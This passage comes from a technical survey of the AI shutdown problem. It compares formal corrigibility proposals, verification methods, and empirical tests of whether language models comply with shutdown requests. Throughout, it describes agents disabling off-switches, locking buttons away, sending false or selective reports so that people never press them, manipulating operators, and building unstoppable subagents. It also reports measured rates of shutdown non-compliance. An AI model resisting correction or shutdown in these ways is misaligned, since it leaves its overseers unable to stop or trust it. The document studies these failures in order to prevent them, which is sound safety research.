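Soares and colleagues start with a normal utility function, U_N, and a shutdown function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action a, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term of f(a) makes up for the utility the agent would lose from a press, and the second cancels the utility it would gain. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not a press occurs, so it won't sacrifice any utility to make one more or less likely. After a press, f(a) is a constant, so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

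Before anyone presses the switch, the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will. In the original robot-and-switch model, working is then worth 10 and disconnecting the switch is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. But if disconnecting itself earns 1.5, its value rises to 10.5, and the robot disconnects the switch. Because the robot is indifferent to both being shut down and losing the switch, a small gain is enough to make it disconnect.

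The agent is also indifferent to whether the machines it builds can be shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing control software for heavy construction machinery. They prove that it won't give up even a small amount of U_N to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. If the machinery can't stop, U_S falls, but f(a) rises by the same amount and cancels the loss.

The agent also has a reason to press its own button after bad luck. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage after any bad outcome, so that people press the button.

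*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that indifference always has some cost of this kind. It considers two conditions on an agent that should be indifferent to an event:

- **Weak indifference.** If one action gives more expected utility than another when the event happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.
- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with more expected utility.

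In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender.

| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
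|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third row to the second and the first to the fourth. These preferences form a cycle, so no agent with coherent preferences can meet both conditions in every situation.

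Soares and colleagues' agent does not bet sensibly on whether its shutdown button will be pressed. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. Designers could keep it away from explicit bets on its shutdown, but most long-term investments are also bets that it will stay switched on.

### Compensation calculated at the moment of the press

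Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, removes the problem with the coin by calculating the compensation later:

f(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x)

Here x is the state of the world when someone presses, and V(R, x) is the value an agent with reward R could expect from then on. If the arm presses after tails, the normal goal is already worth 0 in that state, so the agent gets no compensation for the coin landing tails and has no reason to build the arm.

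Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory. The agent earned a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people pressed a button that changed the reward for a petrol car to −2. They would press it after six steps, but the agent could give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for a delay. Without the correction, the agent lobbied whenever it had any lobbying power, and with enough power it kept people from pressing the button for all 25 steps. With the correction, it never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

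He also proves that the agent acts exactly like one with the normal goal before the button press and exactly like one with the shutdown goal afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent can always act optimally without changing its reward function, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function it holds. The first assumption can fail. In one simulation, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction, and the agent did so for six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it took about 5,000 cars.

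The agent still plans as though nobody will press the button. In one run, it stopped production just before the button press to improve its petrol line, which it then never used. It also disables the button if doing so increases production by even 1%. The robot is in this situation when disconnecting earns 1.5. Holtman proposes making the button harder to disable. For example, the agent could keep its normal goal only while a remote centre keeps sending signed permission messages. People would press the button by telling the centre to stop sending them, and the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key to disable this button. This seems a sensible precaution, but people's ability to stop the agent then depends on the centre's security as well as the agent's goal.

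### Preferences between lives of the same length

Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that needs no compensation. Thorstad sets out the theorem behind the proposal, in which an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects with a press.

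Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it has tampered with the button, since a request may change what it prefers. Thornley keeps the assumption but has the agent prefer one life to another only if both have the same length, a condition called preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). If the lengths differ, the agent has no preference, however much one life is improved, and it chooses at random.

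Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents to do this on small grids. They measured neutrality by −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two possible lengths, this is highest when both are equally likely. The agents came close to maximum neutrality, and for each life length they collected nearly as many coins as possible.

POST alone doesn't determine whether the robot should disconnect its switch. Disconnecting makes it run forever, while leaving the switch connected almost certainly ends in shutdown, so the robot has no preference and might do either. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a fuller version of the proposal, in which the agent decides as though it couldn't affect how long it will run. For any given lifespan, the robot would then lose one step's work by disconnecting the switch for no reward,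 so it leaves the switch connected. If disconnecting earns a reward of 1.5, it is better for every lifespan, so the robot disconnects.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral agent does so only half the time, even if the longer game puts many more coins within reach. Designers may accept this loss when the agent would extend its life by resisting shutdown, but POST treats recharging a battery the same way as blocking an off-switch.

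Hudson raises a different problem, which is that very unlikely run lengths can dominate a decision. Suppose one plan earns 100 if the robot runs for 1,000 steps and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 10. If the robot gives long and short runs equal weight, it values the first plan at 50 and chooses it, even if people will almost certainly stop it early.

### The corrigibility transformation

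Hudson's own proposal starts by letting the agent refuse shutdown or a change of goal at no cost. With this option, it has no reason to spend anything on disabling the switch. The transformation then rewards the agent for the action it would have taken if it were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, δ, for not refusing:

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

R_C(s, a, refuse) = Q(s, a, refuse)

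Q is the long-run value of a choice under the original goal. The agent maximises R_C one step at a time, since Q already includes future value. The table applies this to the robot with δ = 0.1, when disconnecting earns nothing. "Accept" and "refuse" refer to a press at the next opportunity, and the original values assume that the robot refuses all later presses.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Transformed reward |
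|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Disconnect and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours refusing, but the transformed one favours working and accepting. The robot doesn't build the arm for the coin either, because Q is calculated as though a press had no effect, so pressing after tails can't improve the result.

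Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if official signals could never change its goal. He proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible, provided that the goal assigns no intrinsic value to preventing updates. The transformation also causes no loss of performance before the first update signal, if the world reacts the same way to the original and transformed goals.

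The result depends on the robot losing reward when it sabotages the signals. If disconnecting earns 1.5, "disconnect and accept" is worth 10.6 and the robot chooses it. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without losing reward, so developers must ensure that disrupting the signals loses reward. If the agent can refuse, the human also has no strategy that guarantees shutdown on the environment's full tree. The human can guarantee shutdown only if the agent's policy never refuses, so any guarantee depends on how well the agent has learned its goal.

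Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In one, a tile sent a legitimate shutdown signal, another sent an illegitimate one, and the agent could disable either tile. Agents with the transformed reward usually disabled only the illegitimate tile and accepted the legitimate signal. Agents that Hudson hard-coded to accept legitimate signals almost never did this, and neither did agents given an extra reward for being shut down.

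### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt define corrigible behaviour directly, whatever objective produces it. In their model, the AI acts, the human requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI acts again. It counts as shut down only if its subagents have also stopped. Shutdown instructability combines their vigilance and caution conditions with obedience:

- **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that we imagine making the request happen, so the condition also covers requests the human would never actually make.
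- **Vigilance:** the human is certain to ask for shutdown whenever stopping looks better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down is worth at least 0 on average.

These conditions guarantee that the AI does no harm on average. When stopping is better, the human asks the AI to stop and it obeys. Otherwise, the result is at least as good as stopping, which is worth at least 0 by the caution condition.

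A robot that disconnects its switch fails the obedience condition, even if disconnecting earns 1.5. But the conditions don't guarantee that the human can always shut the robot down. Suppose the robot locks the button away and from then on does only good. It would obey a request if one somehow occurred, and the vigilance condition requires no request because stopping is never better than continuing. If shutdown is harmless, the robot meets all three conditions, though nobody can stop it. The definition protects the requests that people have reason to make by their present values, which may not help someone whose values later change.

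Carey and Everitt also discuss causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

and so prepares for both cases without considering how its actions affect which one occurs. This separates it from utility indifference in the robot-and-switch model. Let R_S be −20 if the robot fails to stop after a press. Leaving the switch connected is worth 10 + 0, while disconnecting it for 1.5 is worth 10.5 − 20, so the robot keeps the switch. But if it could earn 1.5 by locking away a working button, it would do so, because the imagined press would still stop it.

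An AI that stops whenever it should can still leave a user worse off if it doesn't obey them. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. It always stops when stopping is best, but a user whose only wish is to be obeyed would do better with the chatbot off.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent will be shutdown instructable if it maximises any reward subject to the three conditions, provided that some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and as they point out, anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, but leave open how close these come to the definition.

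### The off-switch game with private information

In the off-switch game, the robot aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it treats the human pressing the off switch as information about them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human makes mistakes, the robot can defer only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences, so a robot that is confident but wrong about them will ignore attempts to correct it.

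*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and a robot that can each know things the other doesn't. Even if the human is rational and they share a goal, the robot may not wait for approval, as the following example shows.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to delete a file. It can see whether a backup exists, but can't tell the human. Only the human knows whether someone still needs the file. Deleting it is worth 5 if nobody needs it. If somebody does, deleting it is worth 1 with a backup and −20 without one. The four cases are equally likely.

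If the robot always waits, a human who knows that somebody needs the file will refuse the deletion, because allowing it is worth −9.5 on average. A robot that has found a backup therefore expects 2.5 from waiting and 3 from deleting the file at once. Under the best joint plan, the robot waits only when it finds no backup, so it bypasses the human half the time.

Giving the human better information doesn't necessarily fix this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* notes a result from the partially observable game that telling the human more, or the robot less, can make the robot defer less often, because the choice to wait conveys information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the human's message address shutdown separately and requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about tasks,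 so the robot can't treat enthusiasm for its work as evidence that people want it to stay on.

### Ranked objectives

In *Core Safety Values*, Aran Nayebi makes the robot wait by rewarding waiting itself. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, with the largest weight on the first:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or turning itself off.
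2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent says is true, and otherwise −1.
4. **Low impact:** a version of AUP's penalty, adapted to an agent that can't see the whole state.
5. **The task:** the ordinary reward, within fixed limits.

Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible step lowers the fourth term by at least half a point. Weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy the paper's conditions. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points, because the first term falls from 10 to −10, and the task reward can make up at most 2 of them. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the game, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch as it was, even if the human is not fully rational. The robot with the file would therefore wait in every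 case, and the pair would get 2.5 on average instead of 2.75, which seems a reasonable loss in exchange for supervision.

The switch term penalises any change in whether the switch works, so the agent loses as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair such faults, so penalising only breakage would fit that requirement better.

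For agents that act repeatedly, Nayebi's definition comes closest to ensuring that the human can always shut the agent down. It forbids any action that disables or hides the shutdown switch, or that reduces expected human control by more than doing nothing would. If the switch works at the start and nothing else breaks it, the human keeps a way to stop the agent. Nayebi also proves a bound on the probability that an imperfectly trained agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step.

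That bound requires three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by the task's limit. One margin is at most α₄, but M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the agent must heavily discount anything beyond the next step. Even at γ = 0.1, the bound multiplies the training errors by 11,111 over five steps. The single-round theorem is useful, but the multi-step theorem doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead.

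Paul Christiano has argued informally that errors might shrink instead. *The Veto Variable* explains his view that training that rewards deference and penalises shutdown avoidance may make corrigibility a stable state that a system returns to after small deviations. No result yet settles whether this is right.

### A robot that nobody wants to stop

Suppose the robot in the original model can't touch the switch, but can spend one step sending a false report that all is well. The human believes the report and never presses the switch again. The robot earns 0 for that step and 1 for every later one, which is worth 9, compared with 5.26 for working honestly. It therefore prefers to send the false report, just as it preferred to disconnect the switch in the original model, where the values were the same.

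The human could still press the button at any turn, and the robot would stop, so AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off and the response rule are both true. Both formulas treat the human's moves as free choices, so they hold even though the robot has made one of those choices almost certain.

Requiring truthfulness rules out the false report, but the robot could get much the same result by reporting only its successes. Every sentence would be true, so Nayebi's third term would still give the robot the highest score. His low-impact term might discourage selective reporting, but only if one of that term's auxiliary goals depends on what people believe.

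Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition does better, because it concerns what the human does as a result. They argue that an agent that ensures vigilance can't use deception or withhold information to avoid shutdown. But whether the human counts as vigilant depends on the information they have. Suppose a robot always reports that all is well. Its work is worth 10 nine times in ten and −50 otherwise, and only the robot can foresee which. Given the report, continuing is worth 4 on average, so a vigilant human need not shut the robot down. If the robot warned them of the bad cases, they could shut it down in those cases and get 9 on average. The robot is beneficial, obedient and cautious, even though it hides the cases in which people would want to stop it.

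Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits some manipulation if enough good comes with it. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate them into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt prefer a condition on behaviour because it is easier to test than one on intentions. However, Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent not *attempt* to manipulate people seems to be about intentions.

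Requiring the probability of a press to stay the same wouldn't solve the problem either. One commenter on the impossibility proof imagines an AI that wants to make people more intelligent. It can carry out careful studies with their cooperation, or release a virus that makes them cleverer and also makes them love the AI. The chance of a press is close to zero in both cases, but the virus works faster, so sane betting favours the virus. People would decline to press for different reasons in each case. A specification would have to compare their decision with the one they would have made without improper influence, so it would have to define which influences are improper.

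### Successors that can also be shut down

An agent may stop when asked while a machine it built keeps running. Carey and Everitt therefore define shutdown to include all subagents. The formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off covers this case too if "off" is true only when everything the agent has built to act for it has also stopped, but it is difficult to decide which systems to include.

Holtman's factory example shows how easily a definition can leave cases out. The agent is at first indifferent between building a second petrol-car line with a stop function and building an equally expensive one that nobody can stop. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent could no longer achieve its shutdown goal to a minimum degree, and the agent builds the line with the stop function. But the shutdown goal counts only complete cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to include a stop function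 in a line that makes only petrol *engines*. Here Holtman relies on capable agents usually preferring subagents they can redirect, which is plausible but unproved. He also imagines a club, founded and funded by the agent, in which people build engines for fun. Shutting down the agent should presumably end the funding, but it is less clear that it should end the club.

Hudson extends his transformation by letting each agent refuse updates to itself or any of its descendants, and by penalising the creation of agents that aren't corrigible in the same way. This removes the incentive to build incorrigible successors, but it means any ancestor can block a correction. It also assumes that someone has listed in advance which actions create incorrigible agents.

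Nayebi requires every subagent to inherit the same five terms and weights. This is the simplest solution when the agent copies itself, but whether all of an agent's descendants will be corrigible is undecidable in general. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to preserve its successors' obedience above all else might spend all its resources repeatedly checking that obedience.

### Which requests, and in which circumstances?

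Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem would change the requirements so that they apply only in specified circumstances C and allow the agent to cause shutdown requests. In the form relevant to existential risk, C covers the situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad's reason for dropping the ban on causing requests is partly right. A robot that discovers a dangerous fault in itself should report it, even though the report will probably lead someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues ask for something similar when they want the agent to report broken safety measures, so a complete ban would conflict with their own account. But their ban also prohibits doing damage in order to be switched off, and Thorstad's version removes this protection. A better rule would let the agent cause requests only by giving people accurate information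 about dangers it didn't create in order to cause a request.

Limiting C to catastrophes suits Thorstad's purpose, which is to assess whether the shutdown problem supports arguments for existential risk, but it would be too narrow as a specification for developers. People usually ask a system to stop because they suspect something is wrong, before anyone knows how serious it is. The agent would also have to judge whether it was in C, and an agent with mistaken beliefs might decide that it wasn't. If it recognised nine in ten of the dangerous cases and obeyed only in those, it would refuse one in ten of the most important requests. A safer approach is to make obedience the default and let circumstances determine *how* the agent stops, such as by first pulling over or handing back control.

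The table compares the definitions. It evaluates the formula in the first row on the environment's full tree and the rest on the agent's own policy. "If sabotage is costly" means the agent keeps the switch only when disabling it would reduce its reward.

| Definition | Human can always bring about shutdown | Obeys a request | Leaves the human's decision alone | Tells the truth | Successors can be shut down |
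|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off | yes | not required | not required | not required | only if "off" includes them |
| Utility indifference | if sabotage is costly | yes | no, may cause a press after bad luck | not required | no |
| Holtman | if sabotage is costly | yes | won't pay to influence it | not required | partly |
| Causal indifference | no, may lock the button away | yes | won't pay to influence it | not required | yes |
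| Shutdown instructability | only when the human has reason to ask | yes | some manipulation allowed | only as far as vigilance needs it | yes |
| Thornley | if sabotage is costly | not required by POST itself | won't pay to influence it | not required | not required |
| Nayebi | yes, if nothing else breaks the switch | yes | partly | yes, but may be selective | yes, by inheritance |
| Hudson | if sabotage is costly | yes | won't pay to influence it | not required | yes, in the extended version |

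## Verifying, enforcing and testing the properties

How firmly anyone can establish these properties depends on what they know about the robot and its surroundings. With a complete, finite model of both, a program can check most of the formulas and give a definite answer. No general method exists for a robot that might be running any program. For a trained system in a world nobody has fully modelled, developers mostly have to rely on tests.

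### The cost of checking a finite model

The backward search for AG EF off extends to every CTL formula. The program starts with the innermost part of the formula, labels the states where it is true, and uses those labels to evaluate the next part. Each operator takes about one pass over the model, so the total time is proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. With a million transitions and ten operators, this is about ten million elementary steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in seconds.

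ATL is no harder to check, provided everyone can see the whole state. The larger logic ATL\* allows a whole LTL condition after ⟨⟨human⟩⟩. A designer might use it to require that the human have a single strategy under which the robot stops after every request and resumes work after every restart. Checking ATL\* is much harder and can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the formulas are usually short.

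The size of the model is a more serious limit. A model with n independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is locked, has 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing sets of states in compressed form often helps, but not always.

Checking is harder still when information is limited, and it becomes undecidable for teams with perfect memory. With full information, the human's choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the search can deal with states one at a time. If the human sees only a screen, the human has to make the same choice in every state that produces that screen, so the search has to consider whole strategies. With 20 possible screens and two actions, a human has 2²⁰ (about a million) strategies without memory, and 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ when remembering the last three screens.

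ATL formulas also describe one path at a time, so they can't compare how fast different people could stop the robot. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) adds such comparisons and proves that a program can still check the resulting formulas on any finite model. The extended logic can also require several agents to follow the same strategy. A designer could use it to require that one emergency procedure, issued to every operator, stops the robot as fast as procedures tailored to each of them.

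### Adding probabilities

Real buttons sometimes fail. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with P≥q(φ), which is true in a state if the paths from that state satisfy φ with probability at least q. The natural probabilistic version of the shutdown requirement is

P≥1(G P≥0.99(F≤k off))

In words, it is certain that at every step, the probability of reaching Off within the next k steps is at least 0.99.

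Evaluating this requires first fixing how the human and the robot choose their moves. The check then takes polynomial time, but the result depends on the human's habits. Each step is one round, in which the human moves and then the robot moves. If the human presses with probability 0.1 per round and the robot leaves the switch alone, the formula is true for k = 44, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. If the human presses with probability 0.001 per round, k has to be 4,603, even though the robot is equally obedient.

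One repair is to measure the time limit from a request, but a robot that locks the button away would then pass, as it does under the ordinary response rule. It seems better to use different human policies in the outer and inner parts of the formula, so that people behave as usual up to some moment and then keep pressing the button. If each press works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two presses stop the robot with probability 0.99, so k = 2 is enough however rarely people normally press.

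Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, point out that model checking often allows each probabilistic operator its own strategy in this way, whereas a policy designer has to use one strategy throughout. For shutdown, the human should have a separate strategy for each operator, because the requirement concerns what people could do, but the robot should keep to the one policy it actually has.

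Some useful requirements compare two probabilities. For example, a robot should be about as likely to stop in normal use as in an otherwise identical test. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can often check such comparisons in polynomial time. By contrast, the general logics for comparing runs of a probabilistic system are undecidable.

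### Finding a policy that meets the formula

Finding a suitable policy is much harder than checking a given one, partly because the policy may need to randomise. Suppose the robot chooses once between rooms A and B, and the specification requires it to enter each with probability at least 0.5. The robot can meet this only by flipping a fair coin. Other specifications require memory. If the robot must always take the same action in the same state, there are finitely many policies to try, and the problem is NP-complete. If it can use memory and randomness, there are infinitely many possible policies.

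For PCTL with step limits such as F≤k, the problem is then undecidable in general. The proofs take an undecidable question about Minsky machines, which are very simple computers that store numbers in counters, and turn it into a question about whether a suitable policy exists. According to Ohlmann and colleagues, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable without step limits. These results concern whole classes of formulas, so a particular formula in a small model may still be easy.

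Ohlmann and colleagues solve the problem for a fragment they call continuing PCTL. It can express that a condition holds, with at least a given probability, either forever or until some further condition is true as well. It has no "eventually", so a designer can't write "the robot reaches Off". The designer can instead use the backward search to label the states where the human has lost the ability to stop the robot as dead ends, and then require

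P≥p(G P≥q(G not-dead-end))

The robot must then have at least probability p of never entering a risky state, a state from which its chance of avoiding dead ends forever is below q.

This aim differs from making dead ends as unlikely as possible. In one example from the paper, both thresholds are 7/12. The policy that best avoids the bad states does so with probability 3/4, but it fails because it stays out of risky states with probability only 1/2. Another policy passes because it stays out of risky states with probability 2/3.

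The method is a form of value iteration, which computes what a policy can achieve by working backwards from later states. For each state, it stores lists of probabilities, with one entry per probabilistic part of the formula.

1. Start with the parts that some policy can satisfy with certainty by staying among acceptable states forever.
2. For each state, choose a mix of actions, and choose one of the stored lists for each possible next state. Averaging those lists gives a new list for the present state.
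3. Discard any list that is no better than another on every entry.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the starting state has a list that meets every threshold.

A state may need several lists, because a policy that does better on one part of the formula may do worse on another. The finished policy has to keep track of which list it is following. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that every list the method finds can be achieved by some policy. They also prove that the method succeeds whenever some policy would still meet the formula if every threshold were slightly higher. If no policy meets the formula, the loop never ends, so a designer who is still waiting can't tell whether the method will eventually succeed.

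They tested the method on two small grids, where a robot must reach a goal without sliding off the unsafe edges. A wall divides the grid, and the floor is moderately slippery on the right and very slippery near the left edge. The aim was to maximise the probability of never entering a state from which the chance of staying safe was below 0.6. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best policy took the right-hand corridor, even though the robot was more likely on average to reach an edge there than in the left-hand corridor. On a 9 × 10 grid with a hole in the wall, the robot kept close to the right side of the wall, or to the left side if it had slipped too far across. No earlier algorithm handles these formulas, so they could not compare the method with another. The results show that it works, but a grid of 90 cells is far simpler than a robot's surroundings in an ordinary building.

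### Blocking the robot's moves

A designer who can't choose or inspect the robot's policy may still be able to restrict the robot's actions. A *shield* is a program that examines each action the robot proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. For shutdown, the designer can have the shield block every robot action that leads to a state where the human can't force Off, then check the formula again on the moves that remain. In the robot-and-switch model, the only action to block is disconnecting the switch. Once that is blocked, AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is true whatever the robot's policy.

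In *HYPRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) note that existing shields handle only conditions that must hold on all runs, and can't require that another run exists. Such shields are enough here, because in a known model the designer can replace the claim about possible futures with a list of states to avoid. However, the shield has to be out of the robot's reach, and it can block only the actions that the model includes.

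### When the agent could be any program

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also considers an agent after an attacker has overwritten its ranked objectives, so that it might now be running any program. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent might ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, in which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever finishes.

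1. Suppose there were a procedure V that always gave the right answer about agents.
2. Take any program P. Build an agent that runs P one step at a time and does nothing else, except that if P finishes, the agent disables its off-switch.
3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P finishes.
4. V's answer about the agent would therefore settle whether P finishes. No procedure can do this for every P, so V can't exist.

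Much the same argument applies to almost any claim about what a program will eventually do. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is corrigible, or building agents that are easy to check. For example, a shielded robot in a known finite environment is easy to check because the shield limits its actions whatever program it runs. The proof also requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A search could in principle examine every state of a real machine, but there are far too many states for this to be practical.

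If an agent can ever violate corrigibility, simulating all its possible runs will eventually find a violation, but no method can confirm in every case that an agent will never commit one. Nayebi lists three ways to proceed: restrict agents to a class that people can check, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response.

The problem becomes decidable if the verifier checks only the first H steps. If each step has finitely many possibilities, a program could examine every run of that length. But even two possibilities per step give about 10¹⁵ runs after 50 steps, so Nayebi has the verifier simulate a random sample of runs, with noise added to each result to protect privacy. The verifier outputs "safe" if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below 1/4.

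This test is fast but weaker than the theorem's definition of safety, which requires the probability of a violation within H steps to be exactly 0. An agent that disabled its switch in one run out of ten would almost always pass. A lower cut-off would make the test stricter but require more runs. A verifier needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one violation by an agent that misbehaves in one run in 1,000. Simulating more runs also doesn't show what the agent does at step H + 1.

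### Tests on trained models

Developers of a trained model usually have no list of the states and transitions of the world it will work in. They can watch what it does, but observed runs can't establish AG EF off, which requires that off be reachable from every state the system can reach. The runs cover only finitely many states and show only what happened in each, not what could have happened. They can't refute the formula either, since a running robot might still stop later.

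Model-free learning methods have a similar limit. Hsu and colleagues train agents to meet requirements that relate several runs. For example, one requirement is that for every route a firefighter takes, a medic has some route that rescues the victims safely. The method learns from finite samples and aims to maximize the probability of meeting the requirement, but it doesn't prove that the trained agents meet it.

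If a developer has records of 1,000 independent requests for a model to stop, and the model stopped every time, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of the same kind is below 0.3%. But people rarely interrupt a system that seems to be working, so ordinary use provides few such records, and those records may not resemble the cases that matter most.

An evaluation can create branches that are missing from recorded sessions. Biyani and colleagues do this by inserting a shutdown request that wasn't in the original session and having the model respond. This is a practical version of Carey and Everitt's do(request), and each test samples the response rule AG(request → AF off) at one state of the tree.

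They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and tested six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 3,000 tests per model per collection. The requests included a direct order to stop, news that the task was cancelled, and a warning that the token budget was nearly spent. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the signature first. The table gives the percentage of requests with which each model did not comply. The last column comes from 300 tests per model in which the request was plain text and the model could not check who sent it.

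| Model | Coding tasks | Terminal tasks | Developers' sessions | Terminal tasks, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Fable 5 kept working after 23% of the unverifiable requests, but it also stopped for only one of the 32 requests that the researchers planted in data files, so a high figure in the last column isn't simply a fault.

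These figures are averages, whereas a formula that begins with AG applies to every state. On the coding tasks, the models together failed to comply with 0.3% of the earliest requests and 1.2% of the latest. If the specification required 99% compliance, they would meet it on average but not near the end of the tasks. Individual models varied more. On the terminal tasks, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% for the earliest requests to 2.9% for the latest. In the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of direct orders to stop, compared with 6.1% of requests overall.

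The 3,000 tests behind each zero in the developers' sessions reuse the same 50 sessions, and a model may do well or badly on all the tests from one session. If the tests were independent, the model's failure rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If we count sessions instead of tests, we can conclude only that the model would probably fail at least once in fewer than 6% of such sessions.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 for the coding tasks, 0.98 for the terminal tasks and 0.79 for the developers' sessions. Transcripts of real use scored 0.81, so the developers' sessions seem fairly realistic, at least to the two models judging them.

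The method tests only what happens once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. Schlatter and colleagues come closer to testing prevention, because their task environment included the shutdown mechanism. They found high rates of resistance in the three most capable models they tested. Thorstad notes that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

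Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that a clearer prompt ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance in that environment. The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the state, and a failure rate measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

### When the model of the world is wrong

A proof about a model applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate in the respects the proof depends on. Some errors are in the model's numbers. For example, if each press of the button works with probability 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.9, two presses stop the robot with probability 0.96 instead of 0.99.

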